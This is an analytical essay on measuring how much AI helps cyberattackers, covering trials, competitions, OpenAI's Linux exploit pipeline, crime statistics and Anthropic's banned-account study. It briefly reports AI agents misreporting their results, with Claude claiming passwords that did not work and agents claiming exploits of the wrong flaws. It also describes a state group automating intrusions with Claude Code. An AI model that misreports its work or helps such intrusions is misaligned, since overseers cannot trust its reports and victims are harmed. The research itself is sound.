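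Competitions are becoming less useful as a source of comparison. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that only the winning team came close to solving every challenge in the 2025 contest at BSidesSF, an annual security conference in San Francisco. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all, and the top ten had automated the whole process. When so many teams solve everything, it is hard to measure how much AI adds for the strongest of them. And if every serious team uses AI, there is no control group.

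### Who gains most

The RAND trial hinted that novices gain more from AI than technical people do. Data from Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, seem to point the other way. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that used no AI, in a three-day competition with 36 challenges in November 2025. At least one challenge fell to 87 of the 120 AI teams and 441 of the 958 human teams. The company also compared teams of similar rank:

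| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to human teams | Speed, AI teams relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

In the Hack The Box results, the strongest teams gained the most in speed but the least in challenges solved. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. In both the Hack The Box and RAND results, AI raised solve rates more for people who would otherwise fail. The results differ only on speed, where RAND's novices gained more than its technical participants.

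Even the reported speeds differ between sources. Hack The Box reports that the AI teams were 43% faster overall, based on the median time for each challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that they were marginally slower on average. These figures could both be right if a few AI teams took a very long time. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Tang and colleagues similarly found in their logs that people with little security knowledge pursued a wrong idea for a long time because the assistant kept suggesting a next step.

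RAND also grouped its participants by skill, while Hack The Box grouped teams by where they finished, so its top AI teams are partly those for which AI happened to work best. If the company ranked the AI teams separately, the top 5% would be only six teams, and one exceptional team could shift the result. RAND studied people below expert level, and its "technical" participants may have had more in common with Hack The Box's middle ranks than with its best teams. AI could help novices more than moderately skilled people and still make experts much faster.

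The Hack The Box teams weren't randomly assigned either. They chose to enter with an agent, and teams that can build and supervise one may be unusually capable to begin with, which could exaggerate the effect of AI at every rank. The company also calculated a solve-rate ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which could exaggerate the effect further. Suppose 50% of human teams and 60% of AI teams solve an easy challenge, while 1% and 6% solve a hard one. The ratios are 1.2 and 6, which average 3.6, yet the AI teams solved only about 29% more in total.

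The RAND trial is weak evidence about novices using chatbots, but it is better than the Hack The Box data because random assignment makes its groups comparable. The Hack The Box data are more useful as a warning about skilled attackers. If AI mainly saves them time, they can attack more targets, and a study that measures success per attempt would miss much of the harm. The distinction between novices and technical people may also matter less as agents improve. In RAND's second study, the person who started the agents needed no security knowledge.

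### Whether the missing laboratory makes uplift harder to show

The absence of laboratory work makes capability easier to establish in cyber than in biology, even though it is supposed to make uplift harder to establish. Biologists have to test harmless stand-ins for parts of an attack, but security researchers can build an isolated copy of a computer system and have an agent attack it from beginning to end. The copy can have the same flaws as real systems, and the agent uses the same commands a criminal would.

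The tests are also much faster and cheaper. The laboratory trial that METR describes involved 153 novices and lasted eight weeks. Once RAND had built its challenges, testing new models took hours and cost less than a restaurant meal. A researcher who doubts a result can rerun the test and change one thing at a time, such as the model, the agent software or the prompt.

The laboratory also does not isolate practical skill as neatly as the argument assumes. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in that trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. A novice may fail at the bench because of poor technique or bad instructions, and the final result alone does not show which.

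In biology, researchers can look at the step from knowing what to do to doing it and test whether AI gets novices past it, but a cyberattack has no single step like that. Finding a flaw, writing an exploit and moving through a network all combine knowledge with action, and the hardest part varies by target. An agent that excels at finding flaws adds little if the attacker was stuck on something else. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a small amount of uplift would quickly lead to more successful attacks. To do this, researchers first have to know which tasks are bottlenecks for real attackers, and they can't learn that from a success rate in an exercise.

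Most exercises also leave out several difficulties a real attacker faces. The systems usually have no defenders who would notice the intrusion and respond. The attacker does not have to stay hidden during the attack or evade any police investigation afterwards. Some tests start inside the target network, so they do not measure whether the attacker could have got in. Retrieving a token also does not show whether the attacker could turn access into a payment and collect it without being caught, as a criminal would have to.

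In May 2026, after a model had completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, the institute said that its evidence did not show how such capabilities would perform "against defended enterprise systems" (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). That reservation is now somewhat weaker. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models have since broken into a hardened simulated network in which no one had planted a route for the attack. But attacking a well-protected network is still a different test from attacking one that people are monitoring.

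Adding defenders would make exercises more realistic but harder to interpret. Sperisen and colleagues want evaluations to include them, but acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Defenders can also use AI, and a test of attack alone does not measure how much it helps them. Agents might therefore succeed more often in exercises every year while real attacks became no more successful. Biology has defences too, such as vaccines and disease surveillance, but they do not affect whether a novice can grow cells in a flask.

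The effect of these omissions on an estimate of uplift depends on how AI affects the missing stages. Suppose that AI raises success in an exercise from 5% to 95%, and that a tenth of successful break-ins cause serious harm. If AI leaves that fraction unchanged, overall success rises from 0.5% to 9.5%. The gain in percentage points is much smaller than in the exercise, but the ratio is still 19. If AI agents are careless and easy to detect, so that only one in a hundred of their successful break-ins causes serious harm, overall success with AI is 0.95% and the ratio falls to 1.9. If AI also helps with secrecy or with collecting the money, the ratio is higher than 19.

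Biological trials also leave out stages, from setting up a laboratory to releasing what the attacker has made. Researchers in both fields therefore measure part of an attack and have to estimate the rest. They can measure a larger part in cyber, and since spring 2026 the result for novices has been clearer there than in biology.

That result depends heavily on the low success rate of people without AI. RAND's novices had to work out the attack chains within a fixed time, whereas real attackers with little skill have long used malicious code written by better programmers. If such code had raised the success rate without AI from 5% to 50%, the ratio for an agent that succeeded 95% of the time would have fallen from 19 to 1.9, even though the agent's abilities were the same.

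## How existing hacking tools change the measured uplift

Attackers had plenty of help before AI. A vulnerability scanner checks computers and websites for known weaknesses, and an exploit framework is a collection of ready-made exploits with the software to run them. Many of these tools are free, because security professionals use them to test their clients' defences. Researchers and criminals also publish exploit code for particular flaws. An attacker with money can rent ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, or hire a specialist to break in.

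A single tool can work against many victims because organisations run much of the same software. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) cites industry studies in which over 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 companies manage their users with Microsoft's Active Directory. Criminals can therefore reuse on one network what they learned on another, as can penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

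A novice in biology has no equivalent of ready-made hacking tools, since nobody can download a finished pathogen and run it. Most biological trials give the control group internet access and little else, which is roughly what a lone beginner would have. Cyber trials have no such obvious default. Researchers have to decide whether the control group may use a scanner or an exploit framework, whether someone teaches them how, and whether they have money to spend, and reasonable people could decide differently.

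### One success rate and three ratios

Suppose that 60% of people complete an attack exercise with a new AI agent. The figures in this example are invented, but they show how much depends on the control group:

| What the control group has | Success rate | Difference from 60% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 5% | 55 points | 12 |
| Standard hacking tools | 30% | 30 points | 2 |
| An earlier AI agent | 55% | 5 points | 1.09 |

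The right ratio depends on the question. A government worried that AI will turn complete beginners into attackers needs the comparison with a search engine, but that ratio of 12 may be too high. Someone determined enough to set up an AI agent could probably also find a free scanner, so part of the gap comes from forbidding the control group to use such tools.

A police force trying to predict what existing criminals will do with AI should give the control group standard tools and enough practice to use them properly. People who first see an exploit framework on the day of the trial will do worse than criminals who use one every week, so the measured uplift will be too high.

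The earlier AI agent is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to release the new one. It is also the closest comparison for a halt trigger, because existing models would stay in use if training halted. But the ratio of 1.09 leaves out the uplift that the earlier agent already gave.

Hired specialists are harder to fit into the table because they mainly change what an attack costs. If a specialist charges $20,000 for a job that an AI agent does equally well for $200, the agent gives no uplift in success rate to anyone who can afford the specialist. But the same $20,000 now pays for a hundred attempts instead of one.

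Real attackers don't all have the same tools. Suppose that half of them have only a search engine, 40% have standard tools and 10% have the earlier agent. Their average success rate is then 20%, and if all of them reach 60% with the new agent, the ratio for the whole group is 3. Researchers could calculate this average instead of picking one control group if they had good information on what attackers use, but criminals have little reason to provide it.

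### Comparisons with scanners and professional testers

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, by Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), is an early comparison of AI with conventional tools. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some owners have not yet fixed. Fang and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 such flaws, and it exploited 87% of them. Two widely used free tools, the scanner ZAP and the exploit framework Metasploit, exploited none. Without the descriptions, the agent's success rate fell to 7%.

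Because the conventional tools scored zero, the ratio of the AI's score to theirs is infinite, which overstates what the AI added. A scanner cannot read an English description of a flaw, and an exploit framework works only on flaws for which someone has already written an exploit. In practice, the person operating these tools can read the description. The study compared an agent with tools that had no operator, so it showed that GPT-4 could do something the tools could not do by themselves, but not how a competent person with the same tools and descriptions would have fared.

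AI and conventional tools also work together, so comparing one against the other is somewhat artificial. Fuzzing, a common method, feeds a program malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source software. According to Happe, the service began using AI in August 2023 to write the small test programs that fuzzing requires, and by November 2024 Google had reported 26 flaws detected with AI's help. To measure uplift here, researchers would compare fuzzing with and without AI.

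In some cases AI mostly saves labour. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes work with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which GPT‑5.5‑Cyber helped build an automated testing lab in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimated that engineers would need at least several weeks to build it by hand, but nobody tested that estimate by doing so.

In 2025, Happe and colleagues let AI agents attack a realistic company network and concluded that the agents cost less than professional human testers, but that their results varied from one run to the next. Results also varied when the security researcher Sean Heelan used o3 to find an unknown flaw in Linux, as he describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. Happe reports that only 8 of 100 runs found it. Heelan had also chosen which part of the code to search and told the model what type of flaw to look for, so the result shows what o3 added to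 an expert's work.

By late 2026, developers often compared new AI models with earlier ones. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, to selected customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in a website security test, compared with 32% for Astra.

Another of OpenAI's tests shows how a ratio can mislead. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, while the version of Astra that OpenAI offers to defenders refused them all. Treating this as a measure of uplift would again give an infinite ratio, but the zero reflects Astra's safeguards, which an attacker might get round.

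### Long-searched software as a natural control

People with every available tool have attacked some software for decades, including professionals who would earn money or fame from finding a serious flaw. They form a control group that no researcher selected, which is a good reply to the complaint that researchers can choose whichever control group suits them. They are more skilled than the participants in any trial and have had years instead of hours. If AI finds serious flaws that all of them missed, it must be adding something even to a very high baseline.

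Several findings from before GPT-6 Cyber support this argument. Anthropic reported that many of the flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, who had used the company's programming agent to find several Linux flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. "I have never found one of these in my life before," he said. His remark roughly compares the same researcher's results with and without the agent, although he works for the company that sells it.

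A flaw's age can still be misleading, since it may have survived for 23 years because nobody looked at that part of the code. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, is a better comparison because many researchers were searching it over the same period. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, the developers of an AI system say it found three of the four flaws numbered in 2025, in that year's autumn security release, and all twelve in a later batch. This is the developers' own account, and it does not establish how hard anyone else was looking.

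OpenNET's *Модель угроз и особенности оценки уязвимостей в ядре Linux*, a Russian-language report, summarises the rules the Linux developers adopted in May 2026 for handling security reports. According to the rules, many AI-assisted reports are poor, but some have uncovered errors in badly reviewed code, and several researchers often find the same flaw with AI at about the same time. If so, AI in general may give substantial uplift while any one model adds much less, because another model would soon have found the same flaw.

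### What GPT-6 Cyber found

OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Cyber are the largest so far. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated as high severity. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Firefox was already among the most closely examined programs in the world at the start of 2026, and that several generations of advanced AI models had since helped strengthen it. Experts, conventional tools and earlier AI had therefore missed these flaws.

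The other claim concerns the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system. In *A thousand fewer paths to root*, OpenAI says that one run of its automated system validated 948 flaws and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Each flaw allows local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine takes full control of it.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how the system worked. A first group of agents picked out about 7% of the code, the security-relevant part that ordinary users can reach. A second group reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours, and further agents triggered 1,724 of them. Others then wrote 1,169 working exploits, or 948 after OpenAI grouped those that used the same flaw. In a sample of 166 exploits, the researchers identified ten techniques new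 to them and to the outside experts they consulted.

CNA reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so the other 360 are little evidence of what people had missed. Counting only the new ones raises the cost from $1,279 to about $2,060 per flaw. "Previously unknown" here means unknown to the people who maintain Linux. Governments and criminals keep some flaws secret for their own use, so a search of public records would not show how many of the 588 they already had.

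GPT-6 Cyber's improvement over earlier AI is smaller than the headline count of 948 exploits suggests. In July, OpenAI ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same system and obtained exploits for 166 flaws, so the newer model produced 5.7 times as many. But ENTER.CO's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux* puts the cost of the July run at $513,690, less than half that of the GPT-6 Cyber run. Per dollar, GPT-6 Cyber produced about 2.4 times as many exploits. The true improvement could be larger or smaller, because the easiest flaws may already have gone by October and a bigger budget usually brings diminishing returns.

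A security-trained predecessor may be a fairer comparison than Sol. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had flagged over 400 privilege-escalation flaws in "a popular operating system kernel", which OpenAI did not name. If that kernel was Linux and the two counts are comparable, the newer model found less than 2.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Mozilla rated the Firefox flaws itself and, according to Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* (2026), has fixed more than 60 of them. By the end of the ten-day analysis, 61 of the 948 Linux flaws had fixes in the main version of the kernel, 43 more had fixes waiting, and people were publicly reporting and discussing another 299. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* quotes Linus Torvalds,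 the creator of Linux, on the "various AI fixes" in a recent version, but he was speaking generally and did not endorse OpenAI's total.

OpenAI's human reviewers found that 20 of the 200 successful exploits its agents claimed in an early run had used a different flaw from the one assigned. All 20 had still taken control of the machine, so the mistake affected the count of flaws more than the evidence of capability. OpenAI then added an independent check. The figure of 588 could still shrink as maintainers examine the reports, but the result would remain impressive unless it shrank enormously.

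### Would the same money have bought as much from experts?

People who have long searched a piece of software for vulnerabilities may have found far fewer than they could have with another $1.2 million. OpenAI added a large budget and a team of specialists as well as a new model. A fair test of the model's contribution would give the same budget to experts without AI, and nobody has run such a test.

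Prize money is a rough substitute for data on what human discovery costs. Two hacking contests, Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for an exploit of this kind, and OpenAI used these prizes to put a hypothetical value of $18.9 million to $66.3 million on its 948 exploits. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* presented the upper figure as what human discovery would have cost, but the prizes don't show that. A prize may be more or less than the cost of the work, and no contest would pay the full price 948 times. The calculation also includes the 360 flaws that people already knew about.

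At those prize amounts, $1.2 million would buy between 17 and 60 exploits, whereas GPT-6 Cyber exploited 588 previously unknown flaws. Assuming for this example that an expert costs $240,000 a year, the same money would employ five experts for a year. To match the AI, each would have to find and exploit a new flaw about every two working days. OpenAI's figure understates the AI's full cost because it leaves out training the model, building the system and paying staff to review the results. Even if those costs multiplied the bill several times, experts working alone would probably not have matched the AI for the same money.

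The closest comparison with real experts comes from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays people to break into a strengthened version of Linux. On an adapted version of its target, OpenAI's system produced 21 exploits in 112 hours for $32,936. That is close to the 26 exploits of previously unknown flaws that the programme had accepted from all its participants over most of 2026. However, Google had not accepted the 21 exploits, and some of the people behind the 26 may have used AI.

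Human experts sometimes find the same flaws as AI. Two days before a Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that OpenAI's researchers had found with GPT-5.5, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. Most likely, several contestants had been relying on that flaw. If they had found it without AI, then AI wasn't necessary to find it, though it may have done so sooner or for less money.

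Selection also skews the published results, because companies publicise searches that find hundreds of flaws and have less reason to announce those that find nothing. OpenAI says it chose Linux partly because an attacker can reach so much of its code. The rate at which GPT-6 Cyber found flaws there is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on smaller or simpler programs.

The evidence makes it very likely that AI gives real uplift in finding and exploiting flaws, even to experts with the best conventional tools. The ratio is much less certain, and it applies to a team of specialists with a million-dollar budget and a model that few outsiders can use. A novice with the same model might not get nearly as far.

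### From flaws to successful attacks

An attacker needs more than a flaw to take over a computer. The Linux exploits work only for someone who can already run code on the machine, as Hardwareluxx points out, so the attacker must first get in some other way. The Firefox figure counts flaws rather than finished exploits, and taking over a computer through a browser can require several flaws in sequence. Claude Mythos Preview built one browser exploit that used four.

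Having hundreds of flaws also helps an attacker less than one might expect. One working exploit is enough to take control of a machine, so a second adds nothing unless the first stops working. A large stock is useful mainly because it lasts longer as owners install fixes and covers machines running different versions of the software.

How much a newly discovered flaw (a zero-day) helps an attacker depends on the tools that already exist. Suppose that 70% of an attacker's possible victims have not installed recent updates, and that published exploit code already works on all of them. A zero-day that works on everyone raises success at this stage from 70% to 100%, a ratio of 1.43. Among the 30% with up-to-date systems, it raises success from zero to 100%. Many real attackers can choose a careless victim, so AI that finds zero-days adds most against hardened targets, whose owners have invested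 heavily in resisting attack. An average success rate across all victims could hide this effect almost completely.

Finding a flaw may make attacks less likely if defenders find it first and fix it. OpenAI reported its findings to the maintainers, starting with the most serious. But a fix protects only those who install it, and publishing one shows attackers where to look. OpenAI expects that even less capable models may be able to write exploits for published flaws. It also warns that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an outdated system should be assumed to have full control of it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) quotes that warning, which is about what an attacker could do and isn't evidence that anyone has done it.

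Happe reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on misuse of their models and found that, at least in 2025, attackers used AI to speed up their work, not to invent new methods. Specialists can now do more than that with AI, as the ten new techniques in OpenAI's Linux run show, but this is not evidence that criminals are getting the same results.

Exploits that AI writes can also make its uplift harder to measure later. Once someone publishes such an exploit, anyone can run it without AI, and the makers of scanners and exploit frameworks can add it to their products. If researchers then give a control group standard tools that include AI's earlier work, the control group will succeed more often. The measured uplift will fall, even though AI has made attacks easier for both the control group and the group with AI access.

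## Why attack statistics do not reveal AI's contribution

Cyberattack statistics do not reveal how much AI helps attackers, because they swing from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI and miss many attacks. In principle, if AI makes attackers more effective, successful attacks should become more common, and researchers could look for the increase in crime figures instead of arguing about which tools a control group should have. Cyber seems better suited to this approach than biology because police forces, government agencies and companies record thousands of cyberattacks, while biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to count.

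### What the counts include

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints from the public in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and reported losses rose by 26% to $20.9 billion (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Few of these complaints concern the kind of hacking that uplift trials test. Fraud accounts for 45% of all complaints. The crimes that the FBI groups as "cyber threats", such as data breaches, ransomware and other malicious software, make up about 1%.

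Individual categories can change sharply from one year to the next. Phishing means using fake messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money, and the table lists it with the related crime of spoofing.

| Reported to the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware complaints | 2,825 | 3,156 | 3,611 |
| Ransomware losses | $59.6m | $12.5m | $32.3m |
| Malware complaints | 659 | 441 | 893 |
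| Phishing and spoofing complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Phishing and spoofing losses | $18.7m | $70.0m | $215.8m |

Phishing losses grew more than elevenfold in two years while phishing complaints fell by more than a third, so the figures could be used to argue for or against the claim that AI was making cybercrime worse. Ransomware losses are even harder to interpret. The FBI warns that they normally leave out lost business, staff time and the cost of repairs, that some victims report no loss at all, and that the figures omit victims who go straight to an FBI field office.

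Figures from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, show how much an incident total can depend on how people compile it. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analyses 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. The next edition covers 8,257 incidents from calendar year 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). Most incidents in both editions were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The number of other incidents rose from about 1,140 to about 4,020.

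The two editions overlap by six months. If ENISA counted those months the same way both times, the second half of 2025 alone had at least two and a half times as many of these other incidents as the entire earlier period. A change in how the agency collected or classified incidents is probably a better explanation for much of the rise.

ENISA relies mainly on public sources, which record some attacks much sooner than others. Ransomware groups often announce their victims, but Boutemeur and colleagues note that espionage campaigns typically come to light between six months and more than four years later. A surge in AI-assisted espionage in 2026 might therefore not show up fully until 2030. Boutemeur and colleagues also warn that more reports of a threat may only mean that readers are more interested in it, which is a particular problem with AI.

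Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which data definitely reached someone not authorised to see it. The previous edition had 12,195, according to ASIS International. Verizon can count only the cases that almost a hundred contributors share with it, so the 80% increase in its count doesn't mean that breaches rose by that much. Verizon also says that secrecy often keeps the details of those cases from its researchers.

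### How large an effect would show up

Suppose a country records an average of 5,000 cyberattacks a year, with a standard deviation of 15%, or 750, so that about two-thirds of years fall between 4,250 and 5,750. These figures are invented, but the FBI's categories often change by 15% or more in a year. If AI then caused a 10% rise, it would add 500 attacks a year. Even without AI, about one year in four would be at least 500 attacks above average.

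More years of data would help, but they would take too long to collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 35 years of data from before AI and another 35 from after it, with nothing else changing in the meantime. With only one year of data from after AI, they would have the same chance only if the rise were about 42%, even if they knew the old average exactly.

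Small changes in the number of cyberattacks are hard to detect, even when the total is large, because attacks come in clusters. One group can use the same flaw against hundreds of victims, and a war or a police operation can change the total for a whole continent. If attacks happened independently, a yearly total of 5,000 would have a standard deviation of only about 71, and 500 extra attacks would be unmistakable. It is also unclear what counts as one attack. Help Net Security mentions a ransomware attack on a single Swedish IT supplier that affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities.

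In biology the difficulty is that there are too few attacks. Suppose that biological attacks occur independently at an average rate of 0.1 a year, or one a decade (also an invented figure). The chance of two or more in a given year would be about 0.5%, so such a year would be strong evidence that something had changed. But if AI doubled the rate to 0.2 a year, the chance of five years without an attack would still be 37%, compared with 61% at the old rate, so five such years would be only weak evidence that AI had made no difference. At the doubled rate, it would take 15 years for the chance of seeing no attacks to fall to 5%.

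A sudden large increase in attacks would therefore be easier to notice in biology, but a moderate one could go unnoticed for years in either field. This supports the claim that the background rate of attacks hides AI's effect in cyber, but gives little reason to think that attack counts would reveal uplift sooner in biology.

### Other explanations for a change

Even an obvious rise in attacks would not show that AI caused it. Verizon found that exploiting software flaws had become the most common way into an organisation, used in 31% of breaches, while the share that began with stolen passwords and other credentials had fallen to 13%. AI may have contributed, since it can help people find and exploit flaws. But organisations had also become slower at fixing them. They fully fixed only 26% of the most critical flaws, compared with 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from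 32 to 43 days. The typical organisation also had 50% more critical flaws to fix. If AI helped uncover some of those extra flaws, it also added to the backlog, which makes the effects of AI and slower repairs very hard to separate.

Verizon's 31% figure includes every breach that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI, but some coverage credited AI with all of it. A Reuters story was headlined *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents* (2026), and Thailand's national cybersecurity team published a summary, *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), whose full title attributed the 31% to AI.

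### How investigators look for AI's involvement

AI attribution means establishing that an AI system contributed to an attack, not who carried it out. The most direct evidence is in AI companies' usage logs, which show what someone asked a model to do and, if the model was working as an agent, which commands it ran. But each company can see only its own service, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no such log. Boutemeur and colleagues saw signs that criminal groups were moving towards customised tools on local servers to avoid detection.

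Investigators also look for traces of AI use in malicious code. If a program contacts an AI service while it runs, AI is clearly involved. Unusually tidy formatting and long comments are weaker clues, because some human programmers write that way and a careful attacker can delete the comments. The best case reports combine these traces with logs and evidence from the victim's network, but few investigators have access to all three.

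Victims may recognise a faked voice on the telephone, but they usually can't tell whether the caller used a chatbot to choose them as a target. The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related in 2025, about 2% of the total, though they accounted for about 4% of losses. In a study of 602 breached organisations, IBM described one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled. The FBI and IBM figures cover different crimes and victims, so they don't contradict each other, but neither source shows how many of the crimes would have happened without AI.

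Boutemeur and colleagues also repeat a figure from the security company KnowBe4, that more than 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent. In their summary, they broaden this to more than 80% of all "social engineering activity worldwide", which would include telephone scams. Even the narrower figure shows only how criminals write their emails. If they used to write them by hand or copy templates, AI could be involved in nearly every phishing email without increasing the number of victims.

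*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), a working paper from MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security, made a more serious mistake. It examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed over 80% of those in 2024 to attackers who used AI. The figure soon circulated as the share of ransomware attacks driven by AI. But a group's use of AI does not show that AI played a part in each of its attacks. If a group carried out 300 attacks and used a chatbot to polish one ransom note, this method would count all 300. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont also objected that the paper claimed without evidence that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that it included Emotet, a criminal operation that he said had been gone for years. MIT withdrew the paper in late 2025 after the criticism.

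### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

The most detailed public analysis of usage logs is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched the accounts' activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score out of 100. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

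The score is the sum of three parts. Up to 35 points depend on the person behind the account, including how clear their intent is, how skilled they seem and whether they try to avoid detection. Up to 35 more depend on how much the model could help with the harm they asked for and on how they used it, with programming agents scoring highest. The remaining 30 depend on actual or potential consequences.

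Because the parts are added together, an account can score highly without having harmed anyone. An account with 28 points for the first part, 27 for the second and none for consequences would total 55, well above the study's average of 46.8. If the parts were multiplied, as in traditional formulas for cyber risk, the total would be zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that defenders would notice dangerous behaviour before an attack succeeded, and they state that the scores do not predict success. This makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but an increase in scores does not show that damage has increased.

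The accounts are also not a random sample of attackers, because they include only those that Anthropic detected, banned and knew enough about to classify. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and a hypothetical example shows that it could explain all of the rise. Suppose each half-year has 330 serious misusers and 670 minor ones. If the company first catches half of each group, 33% of the accounts it catches are serious. If it then improves its methods and catches 90% of the serious misusers but only 35% of the minor ones, the share rises to 56%, even though the number of misusers in each group has not changed.

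Guru and colleagues do have other evidence that behaviour was changing. In the second half of the year, people asked for help with phishing less often and were more likely to use Claude for work inside a network they had already entered. Most of these changes were below 10%, and only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move between machines within a network, but the changes fit a gradual shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out. The study is good evidence that more of the people Anthropic catches are using its models for serious work. It can't show how much of that work they would have managed with other tools, since the logs don't cover the same people working without AI.

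### What the attackers could have done without AI

Verizon's report offers a partial answer for malicious software. For each function that attackers asked AI to help them build, its researchers looked for known programs that already did the same thing. The median was 55, and in fewer than 2.5% of observations there was one or none. Most of these attackers could therefore probably have found a program with similar functions instead of asking an AI model to write one. (Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of its account data, so the two reports are not independent.)

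AI can still help an attacker who has 55 existing programs to choose from. Security software may recognise those programs, and almost 65% of the accounts in Anthropic's study used AI to disguise code or files. An attacker may also lack the skill to adapt someone else's program to a particular victim. Verizon's comparison shows that the functions were seldom new, but it doesn't measure how much time AI saved or how often the new versions escaped detection.

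Individual cases give a better idea of what the attackers could already do. The best known involves GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for an espionage group that it believes the Chinese state sponsored. Anthropic first reported in November 2025 that the group had attacked about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. The group connected Claude Code to freely available hacking tools and let it explore networks, collect passwords and decide what to try next, though a person still directed the final theft of data. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum score of 100 because it had automated so much of the attack, even though it used about as many techniques as many medium-risk accounts.

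A state-backed group could presumably have carried out such break-ins with human staff, since the tools were public and such groups have long done this kind of work. AI's main contribution was probably labour. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the operational work, but this does not mean that the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks, because conventional tools already automate much of an attack and people had to check Claude's results. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The group may have worked much faster with AI, but nobody outside it knows how many organisations it would have attacked without AI.

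The uplift is easier to believe in a case that Amazon reported in February 2026. Over about five weeks, a Russian-speaking attacker seeking money broke into more than 600 firewalls, devices that control access to a network, in over 55 countries. The attacker used several commercial AI services and got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords, not through flaws in the firewalls. Criminals were guessing passwords automatically long before AI, so a skilled group could have done the same without it. But Amazon judged that this attacker had limited technical ability, and saw them abandon well-defended targets for easier ones. Without AI, they might have attacked far fewer organisations or needed to hire help. A trial that tested only whether AI helps people break into a hardened target would have missed this uplift.

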